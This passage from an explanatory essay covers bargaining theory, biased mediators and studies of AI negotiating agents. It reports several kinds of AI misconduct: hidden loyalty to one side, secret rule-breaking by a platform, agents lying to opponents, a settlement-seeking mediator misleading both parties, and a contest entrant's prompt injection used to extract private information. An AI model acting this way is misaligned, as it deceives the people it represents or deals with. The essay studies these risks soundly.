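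The result describes only one equilibrium of the game, and *A single-item continuous double auction game* (2012) points out that the midpoint rule has a whole family of others. Real negotiators also rarely know how likely each limit is. The figure of a quarter therefore illustrates the problem but does not forecast what will happen in any particular negotiation.

### What an honest mediator cannot do

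Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) proved in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* that replacing the midpoint with another rule cannot eliminate these losses entirely. Their theorem assumes that each side privately knows its own value, that the two values are independent, that the ranges of possible values overlap, and that every value in those ranges is possible. It also assumes that no outsider subsidises the deal and that either party can stay out if it expects to lose. Under these conditions, no procedure can guarantee that a sale happens exactly when the buyer values the item more than the seller does.

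To make honesty worthwhile, the procedure must leave a buyer with a high value at least as much as they would gain by pretending to have a lower one. The same goes for a seller with a low cost, who could pretend to have a higher one. If every worthwhile sale went ahead, these two amounts together would exceed the gains from the sales. In the example with values between 0 and 1, an outsider would have to contribute 1/6 on average to cover the difference, which is as much as the sales are worth.

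The theorem covers haggling as well as sealed reports because of what economists call the revelation principle. For any equilibrium of any bargaining game, a mediator could ask both sides for their true values, work out what each would have done in the game, and carry out the result. Neither side could gain by lying to this mediator, because it could then also have gained by changing its strategy in the original game, which is impossible in an equilibrium.

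Even an honest mediator that never leaked a secret would therefore miss some good deals, so a failed negotiation is not in itself a sign of bias. The mediator would sometimes have to withhold a deal that it knew both sides would accept. In the example with limits between 80 and 160, Myerson and Satterthwaite show that the best a mediator can do is match the Chatterjee–Samuelson equilibrium. If the parties honestly report 125 and 140, the mediator must declare no deal. If it proposed 132 instead, later parties would learn that they can safely exaggerate and would stop reporting honestly. An AI mediator trained to reach as many settlements as possible would struggle to follow this rule.

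The theorem has exceptions. If the seller's value can only be 1 or 4 and the buyer's only 0 or 3, a fixed price of 2 achieves every worthwhile sale. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* (Garratt and Pycia, 2014) shows that efficient trade can also be possible when the value people place on an item depends on how much money they have, a case the theorem excludes by assumption. A mediator that can verify a party's costs from invoices also faces an easier problem, because it does not have to rely on that party's word.

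Another option is to set a price without asking for either side's limit and let each side accept or reject it. This reveals very little, since a buyer who sees the seller accept 120 learns only that the seller's floor is at most 120. *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007) shows that a fixed price captures at least half of the possible gains if the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value. With values spread evenly between 0 and 1, a fixed price of 1/2 captures 75% of the gains, compared with 84% in the Chatterjee–Samuelson equilibrium. In this example, the extra privacy reduces the gains captured by 9 percentage points, and the parties still have to trust whoever sets the price.

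### Experiments on how much to disclose

A mediator might try to avoid the problems of secrecy by telling both sides everything. Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Who Should Know What?* with ten models, using copies of each model to play all the parties. They varied what the agents knew about one another and kept the rules and instructions the same.

In one experiment, three buyers and three sellers took part in a double auction, where everyone submits a single price at the same time. The auction matched the highest bid with the lowest asking price, then the next highest with the next lowest, and so on. A matched pair traded at the midpoint of their two prices if the bid was at least as high as the asking price. Under coarse disclosure, the agents knew how the buyers ranked by value and the sellers by cost. Under full disclosure, they also knew the exact values and costs.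 The table shows how much of the possible surplus five of the models achieved.

| Model | Coarse disclosure | Full disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |

Full disclosure reduced the surplus for nine of the ten models. The auction still matched the right buyers with the right sellers, but the buyers' bids were often lower than the sellers' asking prices. Sellers asked for more when they could see how much buyers would pay, and in most models buyers offered less when they could see the sellers' costs. The agents could name a price only once, whereas parties in mediation can usually revise their offers.

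The effect was less consistent when two agents exchanged goods through conversation. When agents learned the other side's exact values instead of just its order of preference, the surplus fell from 97.7% to 90.8% of the maximum for GPT-6 Sol but rose from 72.1% to 85.6% for Claude Sonnet 5. With ten types of goods instead of two, full disclosure helped nine of the ten models, probably because good trades were harder to find.

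A leak usually informs only one side. In an auction test with four models, Erdogan and colleagues gave the exact figures to only the buyers or only the sellers. The sellers' share of the gains rose when only they had the figures and fell when only the buyers did. In one-to-one bargaining, however, an informed agent could still do worse than an uninformed one that made the first offer.

The researchers also tried a mediator, a third copy of the same model with instructions to maximise the total gains. It came close to the maximum when given both sides' exact values, but did worse than direct negotiation when given less information. This supports telling a mediator what the parties hide from each other. But the researchers gave the mediator the true values, so the parties had no opportunity to exaggerate, and exaggeration is the central problem in the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem.

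Keeping information private can also slow negotiations. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations without a mediator, in which only the buyer knew the demand for a product. The agents agreed in 98.9% of them, but took 2.98 rounds on average when theory predicted 1.25. The delay used up 21% to 34% of the possible surplus, depending on how much value the researchers assumed was lost by waiting.

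### Use by the operator

The operator of a mediator may be able to read both sides' limits, as Adri's human overseers apparently can. Myerson and Satterthwaite studied a profit-seeking broker through which the buyer and seller must trade. If the buyer's value *v* and the seller's cost *c* are each spread evenly between 0 and 1, the broker would allow a sale only when *v* exceeds *c* by at least 1/2. It would charge the buyer *c* + 1/2 and pay the seller *v* − 1/2.

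In the machine sale, limits range from 80 to 160, so half the range is 40. The broker would pay the seller 140 − 40 = 100, charge the buyer 100 + 40 = 140, and keep the entire surplus of 40. Over many sales, this policy would achieve half of the possible gains and the broker would take half of those, leaving the parties with a quarter of the possible gains, compared with 84% in the Chatterjee–Samuelson equilibrium. The broker harms the parties both by taking a margin and by blocking sales that would not be profitable enough for it.

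An operator could also use the information in a later negotiation. Suppose it learns from this sale that the manufacturer will accept 100, and next month it advises another buyer of the same machine. That buyer could open at 101, and the manufacturer would see only a well-judged offer. Neither negotiation's record would show where the figure came from.

Securities dealers create a similar problem because they learn about their clients' plans by taking their orders. *Taking Orders and Taking Notes* (Boyarchenko, Lucca and Veldkamp, 2019) studies whether dealers in US Treasury auctions should be allowed to use or share what they learn. Nobody can observe how the same auctions would have turned out under different rules, so the researchers estimated the effects with a model. The manufacturer would have difficulty proving a loss for the same reason.

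One response is to give the operator a legal duty of loyalty to the parties. Yang and Nyarko describe the main objection, that a company cannot be loyal to its users while also owing a duty to its shareholders. Defenders reply that the law already handles people who owe duties to several parties at once. Yang and Nyarko think the objection has less force for their own system because it does not make money from what people tell it, which may not be true of a commercial mediation service.

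Another response is to keep the information from the operator. In *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference*, Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025) propose running a model in a sealed environment where it retains nothing between sessions and even the operator cannot read the inputs, though they say current technology achieves this only in part. The operator then could not read the seller's floor of 100, but a buyer who knew that the model proposed midpoints could still calculate it.

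## What theory and diplomacy show about biased mediators

Negotiators have good reason to doubt what the other side tells them about its limits, so they may learn more from a mediator they trust. Some political scientists argue that peace mediators who favour one side can be more believable than neutral ones, although neutrality seems an obvious condition for trust. If this is right, a bias in an AI mediator might sometimes be useful. The argument draws on the theory of cheap talk, game theorists' term for messages that the sender loses nothing by sending, that nobody can verify and that bind nobody.

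### What an interested party can credibly say

Suppose the buyer of the machine must also choose the size of a service contract. The seller knows how much maintenance the machine will need, but profits from servicing it and so wants the buyer to choose a larger contract than necessary. The buyer will therefore discount any claim that the machine needs a lot of maintenance, even a true one.

The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed this kind of problem in 1982. In the simplest version, the need *θ* is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the buyer chooses a contract of size *y*. The buyer wants *y* to equal *θ*, while the seller wants it to exceed *θ* by *b*, the seller's bias. The buyer's payoff is −(*y* − *θ*)² and the seller's is −(*y* − *θ* − *b*)². If the buyer took exact figures at face value, the seller would inflate them, so the buyer can believe only vague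 statements.

With *b* = 0.2, a single message can convey at most whether the need is below or above 0.1. The buyer then chooses the average need in that range, 0.05 or 0.55. A seller whose machine needs exactly 0.1 would like a contract of 0.3, equally far from both. Sellers with needs below 0.1 therefore prefer to say "low", and those with needs above it "high". According to the formulas in Jain and Roy (2026), *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice*, the buyer's expected payoff is −0.061, compared with −0.083 if the two never communicate. Once *b* reaches 1/4, a single message conveys nothing.

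### What a neutral mediator adds

Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues (*Mediation, arbitration and negotiation*, 2009) worked out how much a neutral mediator could improve on this. The mediator hears the seller in private and recommends a contract, which the buyer is free to ignore. For any bias *b* up to 1/2, the buyer's best expected payoff is −*b*(1 − *b*)/3, or −0.053 when *b* = 0.2. At that bias, direct talk removes 27% of the loss caused by the buyer's ignorance, and the mediator removes 36%. The seller's expected payoff rises by the same amount as the buyer's.

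The mediator achieves this by adding noise. For *b* = 0.2, one of the best rules is:

- If the seller reports a need below 0.2, recommend a contract of 0.2.
- If the seller reports a need above 0.2, recommend 0.6 fifteen times out of sixteen and 0.2 the other time, at random.

Without the random step, the buyer would take a low recommendation to mean a need below 0.2 and would choose 0.1. A seller whose machine needs 0.19 wants a contract of 0.39, which is closer to 0.6 than to 0.1, so that seller would exaggerate. With the random step, the mediator occasionally gives a low recommendation for a machine with a high need. This raises the average need among machines with low recommendations to 0.2, so the buyer follows the recommendation and the seller is willing to tell the truth.

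An auditor who came across one of the random low recommendations would see that the mediator had proposed a small contract for a machine that needs a lot of maintenance. This would look like bias against the seller, although the rule helps both sides on average.

The benefit depends on how far apart the parties' interests are. At *b* = 1/8, a single direct message gives the buyer a payoff of −0.036, the most any mediator could achieve. If the parties can talk for several rounds, a mediator adds nothing at any bias up to 1/8. Above 1/2, the conflict is so strong that even the best mediator conveys nothing. Between 1/8 and 1/2, the mediator does better than any finite conversation, but only if it follows its rule and both parties know that rule.

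### Mediators with interests of their own

A mediator with its own preferences might not want to follow the rule. When the seller reports a high need, the rule sometimes requires the mediator to recommend 0.2, but one that wanted large contracts would always recommend 0.6.

A mediator with the opposite preference could work well. Suppose it wants contracts to be 0.2 smaller than the buyer needs. Machines that need more than 0.2 need 0.6 on average, so the mediator would like a contract of 0.4 for them. That is equally far from 0.2 and 0.6, so the mediator is willing to choose between those two contracts at random, and the parties get the same result as with the neutral mediator. Ivanov (2010), in *Communication via a strategic mediator*, proves that whatever the bias between the two parties, some self-interested mediator can give the decision-maker as much as the best neutral one.

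But the match has to be close. A mediator that wanted contracts only 0.1 smaller would always recommend 0.6 after a high report, and sellers would start exaggerating again. *A strategic mediator who is biased into the same direction as the expert* finds that a mediator biased in the same direction as the seller can also help, but only where direct talk would already convey some information.

Messages in an AI negotiation may pass through several intermediaries in a row, such as the seller's delegate, a mediator and the buyer's delegate. *Hierarchical cheap talk* (Ambrus, Azevedo and Kamada, 2013) studies such chains when every link has its own interests. If no link randomises, a chain cannot convey more than direct talk, and the order of the links makes no difference. The supplementary appendix (Ambrus et al., 2011) adds that making any one link more biased never creates new outcomes and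 may eliminate some. A single biased intermediary can therefore block information that all the others would have passed on. These conclusions can fail when links randomise, and a chain may then improve on direct talk.

Outsiders may care more about controlling a mediator than the parties do. Arieli, Geffner and Tennenholtz (2023), in *The Value of Mediation in Long Cheap Talk*, consider an informed party and a decision-maker with only two options, such as signing or refusing. A mediator cannot make either of them better off than unlimited direct talk could, but it can greatly increase the payoff of a third party affected by the decision. The result covers only what a mediator reveals about existing options.

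### Why a biased mediator may be more believable

Kydd (2003), in *Which Side Are You On?*, applied cheap talk to mediators who try to prevent wars. In his model, one country has something another wants but does not know how willing the other is to fight for it. The mediator has independent but imperfect information about this willingness and can advise the first country whether to make a concession.

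The same reasoning applies to the machine sale. The buyer, who would pay up to 140, is about to make a final offer. The seller's floor is either 100 or 120, and the buyer puts the chance of 100 at 60%. An offer of 100 gains the buyer 40 if the seller accepts, or 24 on average, while an offer of 120 gains 20 for certain. Left alone, the buyer therefore offers 100, and the sale fails 40% of the time.

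Now suppose a mediator has studied the costs of similar manufacturers. Half the time its evidence points to a floor of 100, and is right in 90% of those cases. The other half of the time it points to 120, and is right in 70% of them. Kydd's argument then runs as follows:

1. If the buyer believes the mediator, the buyer offers 100 when told that the floor is 100, and 120 when told that it is 120.
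2. An offer of 100 still fails 10% of the time when the evidence points to 100. An offer of 120 never fails.
3. A mediator that wants only a sale will therefore say 120 whatever its evidence shows.
4. The buyer foresees this, ignores the mediator and offers 100, so 40% of sales still fail.
5. A mediator that wants the buyer to do well has no reason to lie. When its evidence points to 100, offering 100 gains the buyer 36 on average, and offering 120 gains only 20. When its evidence points to 120, offering 100 gains only 12.
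6. The buyer can therefore believe this mediator even when it advises paying more, and only 5% of sales fail.

The mediator that cares only about reaching a deal gets one in 60% of cases, while the mediator that favours the buyer gets a deal in 95%. A mediator that is neutral between the parties may still be dishonest because it wants an agreement too much.

In Kydd's model, the bias also has to stay within limits. The mediator must favour the party it advises enough to outweigh its wish for a settlement. But if it dislikes concessions even more than that party does, it will hide evidence that a concession is necessary.

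Kydd illustrates the argument with two wars. After Argentina seized the Falkland Islands in 1982, the American Secretary of State, Alexander Haig, sent an envoy to warn Argentina's leader, General Galtieri, that Britain would fight. The warning was true, but Galtieri replied, "The British won't fight." Haig sympathised with Britain, so he would have had reason to give the same warning even if it had been false. In 1999 the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin warned Slobodan Milošević of a NATO ground invasion, and Milošević accepted NATO's terms. Kydd argues that this warning was credible because Russia was a known friend of Serbia.

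The second case is open to other readings. Kydd cites a counterargument that Russia's preferences no longer matched Milošević's and that the threat of invasion was unimportant. NATO had also been bombing for about three months, so Milošević did not need Russia's word to see that NATO was serious.

### When bias does not help

Kydd reached a different conclusion in *When Can Mediators Build Trust?* (2006), which asks when a mediator can persuade two parties to trust each other. In a single encounter, a mediator with no commitment to honesty can do this only if it cares about the issue, holds a moderate position and would not be harmed too much by conflict. A mediator that wants only cooperation fails, and so does one that favours one side, even though that bias can make its warnings credible.

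The 2003 argument also depends on the mediator having evidence of its own. Fey and Ramsay (2010), in *When Is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?*, consider a mediator that knows only what the parties tell it. If the buyer trusts the mediator, the seller has the same reason to overstate its floor to the mediator as to the buyer. Without that trust, the seller can safely tell the mediator the truth, but doing so has no effect.

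Fey and Ramsay prove that such a mediator can bring about only outcomes that the parties could have reached by talking directly. This holds for any bias and any procedure for exchanging messages, as long as either side can refuse a settlement and each side's secret is about its own costs or resolve. They point to a similar earlier result for two-person sealed-bid auctions, the kind of game Chatterjee and Samuelson analysed. The theorem does not apply to the service contract, because both parties there want the contract to reflect the machine's needs, at least to some extent. It also does not count against mediators that suggest terms the parties had overlooked, as Yang and Nyarko's did.

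Hörner, Morelli and Squintani (2015), in *Mediation and Peace*, find more scope for a neutral mediator with no outside information. In their model, each party's secret is its own strength, which affects how a fight would turn out for both. Suppose a strong side would get 0.64 of the prize by fighting a weak opponent, but only 0.40 by fighting another strong one. The strong side will then accept an equal split if it believes the chance that its opponent is weak is at most about 42%.

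The mediator hears each side in private. When one side is strong and the other weak, the mediator sometimes proposes an unequal split and sometimes an equal one. An equal split therefore does not reveal that the opponent is weak, so weak parties can admit their weakness more safely. If the mediator proposes each split with the right probability, it prevents as many wars as an arbitrator who could impose a settlement.

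When both parties claim to be strong, the mediator must sometimes quit and let them fight. Otherwise, weak parties would have too little to lose by claiming to be strong. Hörner and colleagues acknowledge that a mediator that cannot commit to quitting may do no better than direct talks between the parties.

The right model for a commercial negotiation depends on what the parties are hiding. A reservation value depends only on its owner's circumstances, so the machine sale is closer to Fey and Ramsay's case. In a dispute that could go to court, the strength of one side's evidence affects what both sides can expect, so a neutral mediator may be able to help more. Dai and Merotto (2026), in *When Is Mediated Communication Possible?*, find a related difference among competing firms that report to a shared intermediary, such as pricing software. In their model, no mediator can enable useful communication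 about private costs, but useful communication about private demand is sometimes possible.

### Evidence from wars

Studies of real conflicts offer some evidence that biased mediators can be effective. Kydd cites Patrick Regan, who found that neutral interventions were associated with longer conflicts than biased ones. Kydd also cites Christopher Gelpi, who studied crises between 1918 and 1988 and found that a challenger did worse when it was allied with the mediator. This fits the prediction that biased mediators succeed by persuading the side they favor to concede. But many of the mediators Gelpi studied were great powers, and Kydd acknowledges that they may have used threats and rewards instead of information.

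Isak Svensson, who studies civil wars, defends biased mediators on other grounds. He argues that neutral mediators struggle to offer credible security guarantees, whereas biased ones will make the parties keep to the provisions that protect the side they favor. An AI mediator lacks this advantage because it has no troops or aid with which to enforce an agreement.

Fey and Ramsay instead looked for the effect of information by reanalysing a dataset of 688 international disputes, mostly from 1945 to 1984. An earlier study of these disputes had found that mediation promoted peaceful settlement. Fey and Ramsay found that mediators who only passed on information had no significant effect on whether a dispute ended, while other forms of mediation made an ending more likely.

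In one experiment, 212 students negotiated a border dispute between Ecuador and Peru. Mediators who could only relay messages and discuss the problem did not improve the students' average payoffs, while mediators who could also offer rewards and impose penalties did. However, both kinds of mediator made an agreement more likely, which fits less well with the theory that relaying messages achieves nothing.

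Fey and Ramsay draw their strongest support from Burcu Savun's 2008 study, which measured a mediator's independent information by its diplomatic presence, trade and military alliances with the parties. The table shows her estimates.

| Mediator's independent information | Chance that mediation occurs | Chance that it succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 1.4% |
| Low | 5.3% | 6.0% |
| Medium | 23.1% | 18.2% |
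| High | 55.9% | 39.7% |

The first column of percentages shows why success rates are hard to compare. Mediators choose which conflicts to enter, and the parties choose whom to let in. If neutral organisations mostly take on wars that interested states have avoided, they will have a worse record even if they are equally skilled. If states step in mainly when their allies are ready to settle, biased mediators will look better than they are. Savun's statistical model addresses part of this selection problem by estimating whether mediation occurs as well as whether it succeeds.

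Another problem with her measure of information is that embassies, trade and alliances not only help a state learn about the parties but also give it favourites and the means to put pressure on them. Kydd notes, for example, that Haig's long association with British officials helped him judge whether Britain would fight, but also contributed to his bias. The estimates are therefore better evidence that close ties help a mediator than that bias itself does.

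### Whether the argument applies to AI mediators

In Kydd's model, the party receiving the advice knows the mediator's bias. The result changes if that party is mistaken about the bias. Suppose the buyer believes the mediator is on the buyer's side, but the mediator works for the seller and always says the floor is 120. The buyer always offers 120 and gains 20, less than the average of 24 from negotiating without a mediator. Every sale goes through, so the mediator has a perfect settlement rate.

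In theory, the parties don't need to know a bias exactly. Jain and Roy summarise earlier models in which a decision-maker does better when an adviser's bias stays uncertain or undisclosed. But the decision-maker in those models knows which biases are possible and how likely they are, and adjusts for them. A buyer who has never considered that a mediator might favour the seller won't adjust for that bias.

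An AI mediator would be difficult to give the kind of known bias that Russia had. Both sides can infer a government's interests from its alliances, trade and past conduct. An AI mediator's interests depend on training, instructions and contracts that the parties can seldom see. A statement that it favours the buyer would be cheap talk, and it could tell each party in a separate private chat that it favours them. Knowing who pays for the service helps a little, but would not reveal a secret loyalty.

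An AI mediator that is rewarded for settlements may instead resemble Kydd's peace-seeker, with a reason to tell each side that the other will not concede further. This would hurt the more trusting party more, and the more experienced party would learn to ignore what the mediator says.

Kydd's argument best fits an intermediary that is one party's faithful delegate. If the buyer's own agent has studied the market and advises paying 120, the buyer has reason to believe it, because the agent would have said if 100 were likely to be enough. Kydd acknowledges that his mediator is rather like an adviser. His argument therefore supports giving each party its own adviser to deliver bad news, but offers little support for a shared mediator that secretly favours one of them.

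Software may be better than human mediators at keeping to a fixed rule. In theory, the best mediators sometimes have to give a misleading recommendation or abandon a case they could have settled. Kydd objected that such a mediator is "really an automaton", and that a real mediator who wanted peace would not let a conflict happen if they could prevent it. An AI mediator could be built to behave more like that automaton.

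Even an openly biased intermediary can be useful if it follows a fixed rule. *The Bounds of Mediated Communication* (Corrao and Dai, 2026) gives the example of a platform that wants to maximise a seller's sales. The product suits either general users or specialists, and only the seller knows which. The three potential buyers are two general users and one specialist. Each will buy if the product has at least a one-third chance of suiting them. Suppose the product has a 20% chance of being for specialists. If the seller talks to the buyers directly, it can expect at most two sales.

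The platform can do better by committing to a public rule. If the seller reports a general product, the platform announces "general" two thirds of the time and "could suit either" one third of the time. If the seller reports a specialist product, it announces "specialist" one third of the time and "could suit either" two thirds of the time. After "could suit either", the chance of a specialist product is exactly one third, so all three buy. After "specialist", only one does. Because the platform sometimes sends a less favourable message, the seller averages 2.33 sales whichever report it makes and has no reason to lie, so buyers can believe "could suit either" when they see it.

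The platform would gain even more by breaking the rule in secret. If it always announced "could suit either" and the buyers still trusted it, all three would buy every time. The specialist would lose money on average, because the product would have only a 20% chance of being suitable. No single announcement would reveal the violation, because the rule allows that message for either kind of product.

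## How AI agents can represent one side badly

A party that distrusts a shared mediator can send its own AI delegate, whose advice it has more reason to believe. But a delegate can fail its principal even if nobody has tampered with it. Suppose three buyers each send an agent to buy the machine, and each pays 128 instead of 120. The first overpaid because the seller's agent bargained better, the second because its own agent wrongly inferred that the buyer was in a hurry and paid extra to close quickly, and the third because its agent's developer had built the agent to favour the seller.

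Only the last agent is disloyal, but all three buyers see a price below their limit and a transcript of polite haggling. Ordinary failures therefore make deliberate slant harder to detect, especially when those failures are large and common.

### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market the company ran in December 2025, in which Claude agents traded employees' belongings. Claude interviewed 69 volunteers from the San Francisco office for less than ten minutes each, asking what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Each volunteer's answers went into their agent's system prompt, and each agent had $100 to spend. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on Slack, a workplace messaging service, without consulting anyone.

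Anthropic ran four versions of this market in parallel. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. The participants didn't know that the models differed or which market was real. The real one was an all-Opus market. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people met to hand over the goods.

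Based on all 782 deals from the four markets, Anthropic estimated that sellers with Opus received $2.68 more for the same item than sellers with Haiku, and that buyers with Opus paid $2.45 less than buyers with Haiku. Each difference was 12% to 13% of the average price of $20.05. In the mixed markets, people with Opus also completed about two more deals each.

For two items, the seller got a lower price when represented by Haiku than by Opus. The same buyer paid $38 for a broken folding bicycle when Haiku represented the seller and $65 when Opus did. Opus asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby and rival bidders pushed the price to $65, while Haiku asked $40 and came down to $35.

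The people with the weaker agent did not notice. Participants rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), and the average was 4.05 for Opus's deals and 4.06 for Haiku's. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. After seeing the outcomes of all four markets side by side, 17 of them ranked Opus's result higher and 11 ranked Haiku's higher, a difference that could easily be chance. A real principal would see only one outcome, and so would be even less likely to spot a weak agent.

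The experiment has several limits. Anthropic assigned the models at random, but the agents chose their own trading partners. If Opus was better at finding keen buyers, the price gaps reflect its searching as well as its haggling. Anthropic acknowledges that the gaps may overstate the effect. The fairness averages could also hide complaints, because deals that seemed unfair in opposite directions would cancel out. Only 52 of the 69 participants finished the survey.

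The setting was also unusually friendly. The traders were colleagues who volunteered, the company supplied the money, and half the items sold for $12 or less. People might examine a bad deal on a car or a salary more closely, but an agent that loses $2.68 to a colleague's agent might lose more to one a company built to exploit it.

### How large the gaps are elsewhere

Simulated markets allow larger stakes and more varied opponents. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models haggle over real electronics, vehicles and properties. The seller's agent knew the wholesale cost and the buyer's agent had a budget. OpenAI's o3 was the strongest negotiator overall, and GPT-3.5 was the weakest.

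To estimate what a weak agent costs its user, the researchers took 39 cases in which seven pairings of models had all reached a deal. They compared the average price with the one agreed by two copies of DeepSeek-R1, a strong model.

| Weaker model facing DeepSeek-R1 | Price when the weaker model bought | Price when the weaker model sold |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2% higher | 14% lower |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2% higher | 8% lower |
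| Qwen2.5-14B | 1% higher | 7% lower |

The study describes these sellers as earning 7% to 14% less, but those figures are changes in price, and the loss of profit would be greater. If the price of the machine fell by 14%, from 120 to about 103, the seller's gain would fall from 20 to 3. The average price in these cases was about $1.4 million, so the percentages mostly reflect the properties and are weak evidence about cheap goods.

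*The Illusion of Rationality* (Ríos, Manrique and colleagues, 2025) tested six newer models on a sale in which the seller's cost was 40 and the buyer's limit was 60. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only model that tended to gain more than its opponents in both roles. Claude 4.5 Sonnet was the second-best seller but a poor buyer, and GPT-4.1 mini did badly in both roles. In another game, Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed how to divide 100 units with GPT-4.1 mini and kept 83 on average.

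GPT-4.1 mini scores about as well as the full GPT-4.1 on general tests of ability but bargained much worse. A principal who chooses a delegate by its general reputation could therefore get a much worse deal.

People who negotiate for themselves may also be at a disadvantage. In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) set language models against students finishing a negotiation course at an elite American business school. GPT-5 played the buyer in 68 negotiations over the price of a property and took 60.3% of the surplus. In the machine sale, that split would mean a price of about 116. The students did better in a seven-issue job negotiation for which they had just been coached. They took 53.8% of the surplus, but the difference from an even split was not statistically significant.

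Developers have since replaced most of the models in these studies, so the rankings are out of date, but the gaps between stronger and weaker agents may remain. As long as new models cost more than old ones, some people will negotiate with an agent weaker than the other side's.

### Why some agents bargain better

The most detailed explanation comes from a tournament run mainly by Yale researchers and reported in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili et al., 2026). o3, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 played both buyer and seller against one another and against copies of themselves. Each of the 25 pairings negotiated over the same 600 products, making 15,000 negotiations. In a third of these, no price would have suited both sides, so the right result was no deal.

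The agents made formal offers through software commands and sent their arguments separately, so the researchers never had to guess whether a price in a message was binding. All five models had the same instructions, which included advice to open ambitiously and make smaller concessions as talks went on.

One model opened far above its cost when selling, then lowered its price in measured steps. It won the largest share of the surplus and closed the most deals. The most accommodating model conceded quickly when buying, and it got the smallest share and the fewest deals. Bergemann and colleagues relate this to price discrimination, which means charging each customer as much as they will pay. A seller that starts high and concedes slowly learns how much each buyer will pay, and a buyer that concedes quickly reveals this at once.

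Cooperation does not necessarily lose deals. In Eom and Khandwekar's experiment in English and Korean, buyers instructed to be cooperative nearly always reached agreement. Those buyers were all copies of one model with different instructions, whereas the Yale tournament compared different models, so the accommodating model may have lost deals because of some other weakness.

Strong models in the tournament also won a similar share whether an item was cheap or expensive. Weak models did well only on expensive items, where the gap between the two limits was often wide enough to absorb their mistakes. A principal who tests a delegate on one easy purchase may therefore overestimate it.

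Ríos and colleagues offer further evidence that opening offers matter. When copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro negotiated with each other, the correlation between the first proposal and the final price was 0.91, and for Claude 4.5 Sonnet it was 0.78. However, they calculated these correlations after rescaling both prices by the two sides' limits, which changed from game to game. If every seller opened at 50 and every deal closed at 45, the rescaled prices would still be correlated, even though the opening had no influence. Sellers did often open at 50 regardless of their costs, so the correlations probably overstate the effect.

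Models also differ in arithmetic and honesty. In *PieArena*, GPT-5's calculations were correct 99.6% of the time and GPT-4.1's 5.4%. An agent that miscalculates the value of an offer can accept a bad one by mistake. The lie rate was about 40% for Gemini 3 Pro, 34% for GPT-5.2 and 11% for Grok 4. Models that lied more than their opponents tended to take a larger share, and models with a better reputation tended to take a smaller one. A principal who wants an honest agent may therefore have to accept somewhat worse terms, and an honest agent's results could look like those of a weak or disloyal one.

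Some agents are too easy to persuade. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) describes how Wall Street Journal journalists talked an AI shopkeeper into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and the rest of its stock.

### Whether instructions can make up for a weak model

Telling a weak agent to be tough may not help its principal. In Project Deal, such instructions made no detectable difference. One participant told his agent to "negotiate hard and lowball at first", while another wanted to seem nice to his colleagues. Sellers who asked for aggressive tactics got about $6 more per item, but almost all of that came from the higher asking prices they had named in their interviews. Buyers who asked for aggressive tactics did not pay less.

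The agents followed their instructions. When one employee asked for the style of a down-on-his-luck cowboy, his agent kept it up throughout. An agent can apparently sound as tough as its principal wants without getting a better price, though the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a modest effect.

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), the book trade described earlier, tested the question again in a more controlled way. After the real trades, Anthropic reran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. The model again affected the negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. According to 凤凰网, agents told to be tough and unsentimental did slightly better than the others.

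Other research suggests that instructions matter more. Anthropic notes that its result in Project Deal is somewhat in tension with work by Imas, Lee and Misra, who found that people's prompting strategies affected how well their agents performed. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition in which each entrant wrote instructions for an agent that then negotiated against all the others. According to MIT Sloan, the competition drew people from more than 40 countries and involved over 180,000 negotiations. Some familiar principles of human negotiation worked for the agents, and some new tactics appeared. 凤凰网 reports that one agent used prompt injection to try to extract the other side's private information.

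The findings may be compatible, because a contestant who studies the game can write a detailed strategy, while most users will write a sentence or two about tone. If so, a company with a specialist team could gain from having both a better model and better instructions than an ordinary customer.

### Misreading the principal

An agent can bargain well but misjudge what the person it represents wants. In Project Swap, each participant ranked ten books, and the agent inferred its own ranking from a five-minute chat about the person's tastes. 凤凰网 reports that employees gave their rankings to the agents, but according to Anthropic the rankings were used to score the agents. The two rankings agreed on 61% of pairs of books, or about 27 of 45, compared with 22 or 23 by guessing.

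Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, and books are a hard test because taste is difficult to put into words. The agents traded well once the market opened, but the result fell short of the best possible one, mainly because they knew too little about the people they represented, which better bargaining could not have corrected.

The same mistake can lose money. Suppose the buyer of the machine has a deal at 120 and is offered fast delivery at 130. Fast delivery is worth 15 to the buyer, so accepting would raise their gain from 20 to 25. If the buyer's agent estimates that fast delivery is worth only 3, it calculates a gain of 13 and refuses. The buyer loses the extra 5 and may never hear about the offer. A disloyal agent trying to keep the seller's delivery slots free for another customer would refuse in the same way.

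Agents can also misunderstand a budget. A principal who sets a limit of 140 wants to pay as little as possible, but an agent may treat any price under 140 as a success. Zhu, Sun and colleagues found that buyers' agents with generous budgets tended to accept the first price within budget. Average discounts were almost 9 percentage points smaller with the most generous budgets than with the tightest. Some agents revealed a large budget when the seller asked and then paid more than the list price.

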